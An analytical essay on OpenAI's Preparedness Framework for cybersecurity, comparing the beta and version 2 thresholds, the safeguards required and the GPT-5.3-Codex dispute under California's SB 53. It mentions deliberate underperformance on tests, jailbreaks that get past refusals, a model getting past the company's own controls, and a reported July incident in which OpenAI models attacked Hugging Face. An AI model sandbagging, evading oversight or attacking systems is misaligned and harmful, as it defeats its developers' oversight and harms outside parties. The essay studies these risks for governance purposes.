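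OpenAI's results for o1 hint that the scores partly reflected skills other than hacking. The model did no better than o1-preview, and it did about half as well on collegiate challenges. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

The two government institutes ran into the same difficulty when they tested o1 before its release. Their version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their software to help it recover from errors. US AISI gave it ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the challenges, while the best of the other models, which included o1-preview, solved 35%. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

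This reverses the order in OpenAI's card, where o1-preview scored higher, and it suggests that OpenAI's test underestimated o1. The evidence is thin, however, because forty challenges is a small set and the British results were less favorable to o1. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those for a "technical non-expert", o1 solved 79% and the best other model 90%. Nor was o1 ahead at the next level up, "cybersecurity apprentice", where US AISI and UK AISI give 46% for both models in their technical report, while NIST gives only 36% for o1 in its summary.

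On challenges from professional-level competitions, o1 scored 45% in US AISI's test and 13% in OpenAI's. Both scores could be right, because the tests used different challenges, different software and possibly different versions of the model. But OpenAI's "professional" label evidently covers a wide range of difficulty, and OpenAI didn't publish its list of challenges for others to compare. The institutes thought even their own results might be too low, because they had spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks.

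Another complaint, made by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, was that OpenAI had tested a different checkpoint, or saved version, of o1 from the one it released. OpenAI had disclosed in the card that the tested model was "near-final" and that exact scores might vary. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a LessWrong post, quotes an informal response from an OpenAI engineer known as roon, who said progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards.

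Between the near-final version of o1-preview and the final one, the professional score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, while the collegiate score stayed at zero. The same proportional rise would have taken o1 from 13% to about 38% on professional challenges, well above o3-mini and not far below deep research. There is no particular reason to expect the same gain from a different model, but the possible difference is large enough that OpenAI should have rerun the test on the version it released.

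OpenAI generally conceded such doubts. From the December o1 card onward, it described its results as a lower bound on what a model could do, and acknowledged that better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more. This weakens the Low ratings. A lower bound can show that a model has reached Medium, as it did for deep research, but it can't rule Medium out unless the testers also estimate how much they missed. OpenAI published no such estimate for cybersecurity.

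When METR tested GPT-4.5, it warned that outsiders who see only a finished model can offer limited assurance about its safety. It recommended testing models during development, checking whether they are deliberately underperforming, and allowing for known gaps in how well the tests draw out their abilities.

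## How did the April 2025 revision redefine "High"?

About two months after rating deep research Medium, OpenAI replaced the scale it had used. Under version 2 of the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". This definition concerns whether a model would let attackers carry out many more attacks, whereas the beta's mainly concerned whether a model could produce a rare and valuable exploit by itself. OpenAI was still using the version 2 thresholds in September 2026, when it designated Astra Critical.

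OpenAI names two ways a model could remove the bottlenecks: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" and "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

OpenAI did not explain why it changed the wording. None of the twelve entries in its change log mentions a new definition of High for cybersecurity. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers that the log was incomplete, but he understated the change to the cybersecurity thresholds when he described them as "reworded but essentially unchanged".

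### Comparing the two definitions

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall condition | None | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Target | "Hardened" | "Reasonably hardened" for complete operations, unspecified for vulnerabilities |
| What the model must achieve | Proofs of concept for high-value exploits, or a complete operation | Exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, or a complete operation |
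| Finding flaws | Counts only as a step in developing an exploit | Appears by name, alongside exploitation |
| Planning an operation | A person may supply a detailed strategy | Not mentioned |
| Human help during the work | None | Not mentioned, but the model must be "automating" the work |
| OpenAI's stated concern | Scarce exploits would reach many attackers, and professional attacks would speed up | A greater volume of automated attacks could upset the balance between offense and defense |

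The word "reasonably" looks deliberate, because OpenAI kept plain "hardened" for Critical in the same table. OpenAI defines neither term. On a natural reading, a mid-sized company that installs its updates and requires more than a password to log in is reasonably hardened, while a fully updated iPhone or a military network is hardened. The "reasonably hardened" standard applies only to complete operations. A model can also reach High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in any target, provided they are "operationally relevant".

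OpenAI didn't explain that phrase either. It presumably means a flaw that attackers could use in a real operation, which would include many that fetch little on the exploit market, such as a bug in remote-access software used by several thousand small firms. The new wording may be stricter in one respect, because "exploitation" suggests that the model must use the flaw to get in, while the beta required only a proof of concept.

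The beta's reasons had played down the discovery of vulnerabilities, but version 2 includes it in the definition of High. This part of the definition requires both "discovery" and "exploitation", so a model that reports thousands of bugs but can't exploit any of them does not qualify by this route. Mowshowitz's summary of the new threshold mentions only "automating vulnerability discovery", which makes High sound much easier to reach than it is. The word "discovery" is also somewhat ambiguous. It could mean finding a previously unknown flaw or finding that a particular server has a well-known one. Ordinary scanning software already does the latter, so a model that did the same would hardly be removing a bottleneck.

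The definition no longer mentions a person giving the model a detailed strategy. OpenAI may have meant that the model must now make its own plan, which would raise the bar, or that it doesn't matter who makes the plan. The second is more likely, because devising "novel strategies" from a high-level goal is still one of the ways to reach Critical. Model C, the imaginary agent that follows a person's written plan to copy a company's payroll records, could therefore still be High. Its rating in the beta depended on what OpenAI meant by "the above tasks", a phrase the revision removed. Model C no longer has to write a high-value exploit, only to succeed against a reasonably hardened company. But if somebody has to write a new plan for every victim, planning remains a bottleneck.

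"Automating" is also a looser condition than the beta's "without human intervention", because automation can be partial. OpenAI describes the danger as "significantly automating" attacks, which is less than automating them completely. A model that needed a person to approve one step of every break-in would fail the beta's condition but could meet the new one.

### Why volume became the concern

In the beta, OpenAI defined High separately for each category, and the definitions had little in common. Version 2 defines it the same way for every category, as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a High model therefore makes familiar kinds of attack more common or more damaging, but it need not make new kinds possible.

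The specific risk OpenAI gives for High is that removing the bottlenecks "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". This balance between what attackers can do and what defenders can withstand depends partly on skilled attackers being few and their work taking time. OpenAI is concerned that a model could multiply the volume of existing attacks without making any of them more sophisticated.

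If a ransomware gang has ten skilled intruders who each break into one company a week, and a break-in costs the victim $4 million on average, the gang does about $2 billion of damage a year. A model that let each intruder run a hundred break-ins at once would raise the total to about $208 billion, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The calculation assumes that the gang can find 52,000 suitable victims a year and that nobody improves their defenses. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix weaknesses, but the gang only needs enough victims who are slow to do so.

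This reasoning covers the danger of a model producing ordinary attacks in bulk, which OpenAI's reasons in the beta had left out. Version 2 also partly meets SaferAI's request to link each threshold to the harm that could follow, with a column for the "associated risk of severe harm". But in the cybersecurity entry for High, OpenAI mentions only an upset balance between attackers and defenders, not the deaths or financial losses that could result, and it doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

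In version 2, OpenAI also includes the danger of a model getting past the company's own controls among its reasons for the High threshold. In the beta, it had raised this concern only for Critical, where it mentioned attacks on its own infrastructure.

### Examples or a complete list?

OpenAI introduced the two routes to High with the words "including by". "Including" normally introduces examples, so a model that removed the bottlenecks in some third way would also be High. But the capital "OR" between the routes suggests that the list is complete, because OpenAI also put one between the alternatives for Critical, where the list plainly is complete. Mowshowitz's summary also treats the two routes as the only ones, adding an "either" that is not in the original.

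Suppose a model rewrites an attacker's malware every few minutes so that antivirus programs never recognize it. The model doesn't find vulnerabilities or carry out an operation, but it may remove one of the main limits on how many machines a gang can infect. It would be High only if the routes are examples rather than a complete list.

The routes are probably best read as examples, with any other route having to be about as serious. In the beta, OpenAI called non-programming tasks such as translation "a sizable bottleneck for threat actors", but still rated help with them Low. If removing any bottleneck were enough, a very good translation model would be High in cybersecurity, which OpenAI can't have intended. The general definition of High prevents this because it also requires the capability to significantly increase the risk of severe harm.

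The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 supports this. Its middle tier reuses the definition but first describes a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This emphasizes what attackers gain and treats the two kinds of automation as ways of gaining it. The tier's examples include both long, stealthy campaigns and short, aggressive ones, as well as enough consistency "to scale damage or avoid discovery". Although the document is not an official interpretation of version 2, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" when it announced the new document, and the shared wording probably means the same thing in both.

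The overall condition can also keep a model out of High. A model might be able to break into a reasonably hardened company alone, but succeed only once in two hundred attempts and set off alarms in the rest. It would have automated an operation, in a sense, but no gang could scale up its business with it, so it wouldn't count if the routes are ways of removing bottlenecks.

The word "existing" is also a difficulty, because OpenAI gave no baseline date for cybersecurity. The biological threshold in version 2 compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and the threshold for AI self-improvement uses 2024 as its baseline. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck for every attacker, it is unclear whether an equally capable OpenAI model still removes an "existing" one. On a literal reading it wouldn't, and the threshold would rise each time the industry's models improved. OpenAI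 dealt with rival developers in a separate clause about safeguards, which suggests that it did not mean to deal with them here.

### Three more imaginary models

Model D attacks ordinary companies. Given a company's name, it tries leaked passwords, finds a badly configured server, moves through the network and encrypts the files, all without help. It has never written a new exploit, and its victims are competent but unremarkable at security. Under the beta, model D clearly does not reach High by the exploit route. It reaches High by the operations route only if "the above tasks" excluded exploit development and its victims counted as hardened, and a rater could reasonably have doubted both. Under version 2 it is High, which makes it the clearest case of a lower bar.

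Model E can write a zero-click exploit for a fully updated phone, but it needs three months and $5 million of computing power, and a wealthy buyer could get a similar exploit on the market for less. Model E is clearly High under the beta, because OpenAI set no limit on time or cost. Under version 2, one rater could call it High because it has automated the discovery and exploitation of a relevant vulnerability, while another could argue that it has removed no bottleneck, since anyone able to afford the model could already afford the exploit. If the second rater is right, version 2 sets a higher threshold than the beta for models that are capable but expensive to run.

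Model F is the future GPT-5 that Mowshowitz imagined in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. It puts high-value exploits within reach of many more people, but the beta rated it Medium because they have to keep helping it. Under version 2, it removes a clear bottleneck, the shortage of experts, so it would be High if the two routes are only examples. If they are a complete list, the rating depends on whether a model that does most of the work with a person's help is "automating" it.

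Overall, the revision lowered the threshold for High. OpenAI accepted weaker targets and less valuable flaws, and it dropped the condition that nobody intervene. The exception is a model whose attacks are too slow, costly or unreliable to repeat, though its successors usually become cheaper and more reliable within a generation or two. The lower threshold doesn't mean any existing model had crossed it. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in cybersecurity.

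### What happened to Low and Medium

OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". At first this seems to conflict with the beta, in which Medium was the highest level at which a model could be released.

But if OpenAI may release every model below High, it only needs to decide whether a model is High, not whether a weaker model is Low or Medium. The beta's release rules did not depend on the distinction between Low and Medium. OpenAI's reason is correct for models that have never reached High.

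It is less convincing for a model that has reached High. Under the beta, safeguards had to bring such a model down to Medium, a level the beta defined. Under version 2, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't describe how much risk may remain. Mowshowitz thought the two requirements were mostly the same in practice.

OpenAI had a good reason to change how it checked safeguards. Its earlier method was to rerun the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, which OpenAI calls a "flawed approach" in the change log. A model that refuses every hacking request in a test may still comply when a user disguises the request. But OpenAI could have dropped that method and kept Medium as a description of acceptable risk.

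Outside OpenAI, Mowshowitz was sad to see the lower levels go because they had helped him think about how dangerous a model was and what might change that. He acknowledged the case against them: everyone had agreed to the release of Medium models, and "every decent model is going to be at least Medium anyway". OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings don't support that last point, since it had recently rated GPT-4.5 Low. Under version 2, GPT-4.5 and deep research would both be below High, despite the wide gap between their scores. Readers can still compare the scores, but they no longer have OpenAI's judgment of whether the difference matters.

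In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sort each provision of version 2 by how strongly it pushes OpenAI to act, from allowing an action to requiring it. They conclude that by removing the lower levels, OpenAI "encourages" the release, without additional safeguards, of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. Their example is o1, which OpenAI released with Medium ratings for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks.

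But OpenAI released o1 under the beta, so the example shows that the permission predates version 2. The phrase "Medium capabilities for severe harm" is also misleading for cybersecurity, where the beta's Medium could mean only halving the time an experienced attacker needs for a task. A better version of the criticism is that OpenAI no longer has to notice when a model reaches that level.

A lower level returned in 2026. The bottom tier for cyber offense in the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both models that are no more useful than public resources and models that give "material technical assistance" to operations using known methods. It roughly combines the old Low and Medium. OpenAI evidently still found such a tier useful for describing models to regulators, though it had found no use for one in its own decisions.

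### Does cybersecurity meet the five criteria?

A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable" to belong in a Tracked Category. OpenAI says a framework published by Meta partly informed this list. OpenAI does not show how cybersecurity meets each criterion, and the category meets some more easily than others.

A *plausible* risk needs a causal pathway to severe harm, and cybersecurity has at least two. Attackers could cause enormous losses through many ordinary break-ins, as in the ransomware example, or through a few attacks on systems that people's lives depend on, such as a power grid. Both pathways also satisfy *severe*. The two criteria overlap so much that it is hard to think of a risk that would meet only one.

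A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Cybersecurity meets this criterion less clearly, because OpenAI itself has doubts about capture-the-flag challenges. Version 2's worked example of a capability test is about biological weapons. Still, testers don't need anyone's permission to build a realistic network and see whether a model breaks into it. Nuclear risks are much harder to test, and OpenAI moved them out of the Tracked Categories partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. By comparison, cybersecurity is measurable, if the criterion requires only that good tests be possible.

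Cybersecurity meets the *net new* criterion, even though OpenAI defines High as an increase in existing risks, because a new scale is enough. Criminals were already shutting down hospitals and stealing records in 2021, the criterion's reference year, but ten intruders could not have broken into 52,000 companies in a year with the tools available then.

Cybersecurity has the most trouble meeting the criterion *instantaneous or irremediable*. An attack that cuts the power to a city's hospitals meets it. It is less clear whether a year of ransomware attacks does, since each victim is harmed at once but the total harm builds up over months, which gives companies time to install fixes and police time to make arrests. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also cut off the attackers' access once it notices them. The danger OpenAI gives as its reason for High, a growing volume of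 attacks, therefore fits this criterion least well. Attacks on military and industrial systems fit much better, but OpenAI mentions those in its reasons for Critical.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it wrote that many of the risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the category did not fit the criteria, but it did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. Mowshowitz, who strongly opposed the decision, could find only one technical ground for it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He replied that mass persuasion might be irremediable, because the people persuaded would not want to undo it.

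The comparison with cybersecurity is awkward for OpenAI. Cybersecurity also needs a response from society, since OpenAI can't install other people's software updates, and version 2 commits the company to contributing to better cyberdefense policies when a model reaches High. Persuasion was also no more distant a risk, since OpenAI had rated o1 Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity. The best argument for treating them differently is that a break-in is easier to confirm than a model's effect on an election. Testers can tell whether a model got into a network, and a victim soon knows that its computers don't work. OpenAI's published explanation doesn't include this argument.

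To measure how much the criteria leave out, Coggins and colleagues compared version 2 with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 types. They found that OpenAI gives low priority to evaluating 21 of those types. OpenAI does evaluate the type that covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but not the one that covers fraud and scams. The count is weak evidence on whether OpenAI chose the right types, because many of the others, such as unequal performance across groups, were never candidates for a policy about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. But the comparison does show that how OpenAI defines cybersecurity matters, because a model that ran a million scams without hacking anything could do great damage and never come under the category.

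Mowshowitz objected to listing threats in advance. He thought a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" was bound to fail against a system more capable than the people who wrote the list. In cybersecurity, reading "including by" as introducing examples rather than a complete list would partly meet his objection, since OpenAI could then rate a model High for a method of attack that nobody had foreseen.

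### Was the new threshold still too high?

Mowshowitz still worried that the High threshold might be too high in cybersecurity, and that a model could go from High to Critical very quickly. Stein-Perlman had similarly complained that the beta's thresholds were too high.

Under the new wording, the case for that complaint rests on the word "automating". Models may make human attackers far more productive well before they can replace them. If a model made every professional criminal five times faster but always needed one to operate it, the harm could be very large, and OpenAI could still say that the model had automated nothing. Model F raises the same problem. Under Version 2, OpenAI could rate both models High by treating the removal of bottlenecks as the test and automation as one example. But Version 2 doesn't require that reading, and a company under pressure to release a model has a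 reason to prefer the narrower one.

That freedom comes from the definition's vagueness. "Bottlenecks", "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" all depend on judgment, and OpenAI dropped the beta's only number, the twofold time saving, along with Medium. OpenAI says numbers belong in the tests, as indicator thresholds. This lets it replace a test that has become too easy without rewriting the framework. But as Mowshowitz pointed out, version 2 doesn't specify the tests, so a reader can't tell from it how much to trust the result.

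Other companies have had similar trouble. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that every member firm has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that thresholds for them can be hard to set and evaluate. This makes the vagueness of OpenAI's threshold easier to understand, although Magic and Meta had already published more exact ones.

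In 2023, Mowshowitz wanted Critical to cover a model that could attack a substantial share of software, whereas the beta required all of it. OpenAI moved towards his position in version 2, which requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems", though he did not remark on the change. Because OpenAI also lowered High, this did not necessarily narrow the gap between the two levels. Mowshowitz's concern about speed has held up better, as only about seven months separated the first model that OpenAI treated as High from the first that it designated Critical.

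## What must OpenAI do once a model reaches High?

When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against theft and put safeguards in place before releasing it. Both versions of the framework include these duties, but they differ on how OpenAI shows that the safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, OpenAI repeated its capability tests, while under version 2 it argues in a Safeguards Report that the safeguards are sufficient, and the model's rating stays at High. Version 2 also has a duty, only in the cybersecurity row, that covers OpenAI's internal use of a High model. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California law by not meeting this duty.

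| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation score of Medium or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| How OpenAI checks the safeguards | Repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | Tests each safeguard and writes a Safeguards Report |
| Security | Hardened against theft by the time the model reaches High | Controls meeting a "High standard", starting during development |
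| Use inside OpenAI | No duty concerning alignment below Critical | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and mitigations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Help for defenders | None required | Contributions to better cyberdefense policies and tools |

### Why OpenAI stopped relying on a second score

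In the beta, OpenAI illustrated these rules with the example of a newly trained model that scores High in persuasion. The SAG chair accepts the evidence, which blocks the release and requires OpenAI to protect the model from whoever would most want to steal it, probably foreign disinformation groups. The Preparedness team adds mitigations and keeps testing the model, which still scores High without them but falls to Medium with them. An outside audit confirms the result, and OpenAI releases the model.

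OpenAI restated the Medium rule in its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, two months before dropping the rule. In version 2, OpenAI called the repeat tests "flawed" and replaced them with a more thorough assessment of each safeguard, but it didn't explain the flaw.

The main problem is that a capability test doesn't measure the strength of a safeguard. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 hacking challenges, and after training to refuse such requests it declines 95 of them and solves 4. Its score has fallen from 70% to 4%, but it can still hack. If a user finds a wording that gets past the refusals, the model will again solve about 70% of the challenges. The beta told testers to look for the worst known case with safeguards in place, so a careful tester would have tried some disguised requests. But the result would still have been a count of challenges solved, and OpenAI needed to know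 how long an attacker would take to get past the refusals and whether anyone would notice.

The method could also make good safeguards look useless. OpenAI suggested in the beta that releasing a model only to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, but a model solves as many challenges for a trusted user as for anyone else. Monitoring and account bans don't change the score either. A company that relied on these measures could never have moved a model from High to Medium by rerunning the tests, even if the measures worked well.

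Version 2 assesses capability separately from safeguards. OpenAI runs the capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also counts any remaining refusals as successes, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. So a refusal that would have lowered a model's post-mitigation score under the beta now counts towards a High rating.

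### From test results to a release

OpenAI first runs automated tests and sends the results to the SAG in the Capabilities Report. A model that reaches the indicative thresholds isn't automatically High, because the SAG also considers other evidence and how sound the tests are. Before it decides, the SAG can ask for a "deep dive", such as a trial by human experts or an outside laboratory. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the SAG's finding.

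For the Safeguards Report, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a particular release could lead to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. It chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what result is good enough. The report contains those measurements, an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable weaknesses in the evidence.

One entry on the list might be a ransomware gang using the model to break into thousands of companies. OpenAI could address this threat with any of three claims about malicious users.

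*Robustness* means the gang can't get the model to help. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, or filter dangerous material out of its training data. To test the refusals, it could hire experts to try to get past them and record how much effort each success took. It could also offer public rewards for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

With *usage monitoring*, the model may help attackers, but OpenAI catches them in time. Other AI models scan requests and answers, people review the suspicious ones, and OpenAI blocks the attackers' accounts. The useful measurements are the share of harmful requests the monitors catch, the share of alarms that are false, how quickly people review flagged cases, and how many accounts a tester can open without OpenAI noticing.

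*Trust-based access* means keeping the model from people who would use it for cyberattacks. OpenAI might release it first to customers it knows, verify users' identities, and stop banned users from returning under new names.

OpenAI needs only "one or more" of these claims for each known path to harm. The monitoring claim also allows some damage, since OpenAI only has to stop the gang before its misuse reaches "an unacceptable scale". If each break-in costs a victim $4 million, a gang that OpenAI shut out after a thousand break-ins would have done $4 billion of damage, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions that count as severe harm. OpenAI may well set its own limit much lower, but version 2 doesn't require it to.

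All three claims fail if somebody steals the model. A thief with the weights can train away the refusals and run the model on private machines, where OpenAI can't monitor it or control who uses it. Both versions therefore require strong security even before release. In the beta, OpenAI set the goal of stopping anyone from escaping its controls through theft, and suggested measures such as limiting access to a list of named people.

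Version 2 instead lists practices under six headings. They include giving staff only the access their jobs require, having several people approve changes to critical systems, keeping a security team on call day and night, and hiring outside auditors. These are sensible, but most would fit the security policy of any large software company. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers the practices should keep out, though it had at least named a likely thief in the beta's persuasion example.

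Once it has both reports, the SAG can recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, such as a narrower release. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership then decides. If OpenAI later finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it has to review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but version 2 doesn't require it to withdraw the model during the review.

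A Safeguards Report can also cover later models. Version 2 applies to releases whose risks an existing report doesn't address, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Later models may therefore inherit both the protections and the mistakes of the first report in their category.

OpenAI published a summary of its first cybersecurity Safeguards Report in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. It acknowledged that someone might still discover a jailbreak that works on every request. It considered that risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, its monitors could still catch people using them, and it expected to respond quickly to any that became public. It also listed six other areas of remaining risk. For example, a criminal might pass the identity checks, or split a large attack into small requests that each look harmless. OpenAI didn't estimate how likely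 severe harm still was, so readers can't tell how much risk the SAG was willing to accept.

### If a rival releases an unprotected model

OpenAI's safeguards do less good if attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The ransomware gang would simply use the other model, while honest security engineers put up with OpenAI's restrictions. Version 2 therefore lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it can make the change only on three conditions:

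- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI wrote that it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's in order to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety". If two companies both followed this rule, neither could let its safeguards drop below the other's. But the rule gives little protection against a single reckless company. If a rival released a model with no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the rule by adding one simple filter.

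The condition about overall risk provides most of the protection. If the rival has published its model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model, and a second one that gives attackers the same help may add little danger. But looser safeguards could add a lot if OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to use, or if the rival could still withdraw its own. The clause even covers a rival that has developed a dangerous model but not released it. It is hard to see how OpenAI could meet the condition in that case, since attackers would have gained nothing yet.

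OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their safeguards. That part of version 2 does not require public disclosure. The SAG could accept a weaker safeguard because a similar model was already on the market, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary judgment about sufficiency without having to announce it.

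### Safeguards against the model itself

The cybersecurity row is the only one in which OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Internal deployment means that OpenAI's own staff use the model, for instance to write code. This requirement addresses the risk of a model getting past the company's own controls.

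The beta had no equivalent at High. Version 2 doesn't define "large-scale" or give figures for users or computing power. The term presumably covers a coding agent that most of the research staff use every day, but not a trial by twenty engineers.

OpenAI can meet the duty by establishing one or more of five claims:

- The model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously.
- The model consistently applies human values, even in unfamiliar situations.
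- The model consistently follows instructions, and those instructions rule out severe harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions.
- The model lacks the permissions and connections it would need to do the damage.

For the claim about autonomy, OpenAI suggests a test of long-range autonomy as evidence. The test would have to show that the model can't carry out the threat's whole sequence of actions without a person directing it.

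### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. In a note in the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording on internal deployment was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

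OpenAI also conceded in the card that its existing monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for about five months, but asynchronously, so the system didn't check the model's actions before they took effect. OpenAI thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment.

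The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the law took effect in January. It requires major AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Fines could reach millions of dollars.

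The group argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered the duty and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. It also said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The group said that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

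OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote that he had read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

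### Does the wording support OpenAI?

The text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The table of Tracked Categories puts the risks at each threshold next to the safeguards against them, and the cybersecurity entry for High contains two risks. One is that attackers will carry out far more attacks. The other, which OpenAI introduced with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is that a model will get past OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards against misalignment are plainly meant for this second risk. If it arises only in models with long-range autonomy, requiring those safeguards for a model without that autonomy would be odd.

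But OpenAI attached the condition to the risk, not the duty. The duty applies to any large-scale internal deployment.

The list of five acceptable claims is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. One of the five is that the model lacks autonomy. If the duty applied only to models that had already shown long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever make that claim. The claim makes much more sense if the duty covers every High model in large-scale internal use, and a lack of autonomy is one way to meet it.

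Version 2 also lists long-range autonomy in its table of Research Categories, which are capabilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. The entry calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Taken literally, any High model needs the report, even one without long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed one for both cybersecurity and biology, since OpenAI treated it as High in each. ChatGPT agent, the first release OpenAI treated as High in biology, would have needed one in July 2025.

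However, the literal reading is probably wrong. The entry is under the heading "Potential response", and most of the entries around it describe what OpenAI would do after finding a capability. For example, if OpenAI found that a model could survive and copy itself, it would start tracking that capability. Read the same way, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report when a model has that capability and is also High in some category. This is close to the rule that OpenAI says it intended.

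Under OpenAI's interpretation, the separate cybersecurity duty would add little, because the Research Categories table would already cover a High model with long-range autonomy. The duty would still make a "potential" response a firm requirement for cybersecurity, but it has a clearer purpose if it also covers models that haven't shown long-range autonomy.

Overall, the framework's wording favors the Midas Project's view that the duty applied, assuming OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale. But it also favors OpenAI's view of what the duty required, because a well-supported finding that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy would have been enough. OpenAI would still have had to put that finding in a Safeguards Report, along with the evidence and its limitations, and ask the SAG whether it was sufficient. The SAG agreed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, so the company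 may have come closer to complying than its critics allowed.

The evidence for that finding was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks for models working at a command line. Other results in the card were mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. But when Irregular, an AI security company, tested the model on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

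OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because there was no evidence to the contrary. OpenAI could hardly have ruled out long-range autonomy without robust tests. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

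### What happened after February

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy OpenAI's narrower reading too. In the statement Nolan published, OpenAI promised a technical report but didn't discuss the internal-deployment duty.

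The duty may not have covered the incident in any case, because the models were being used in an internal test, which is not obviously a "large-scale internal deployment". Even if everyone had agreed on what the duty meant, it would have left a gap, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before most of the staff have access to it.

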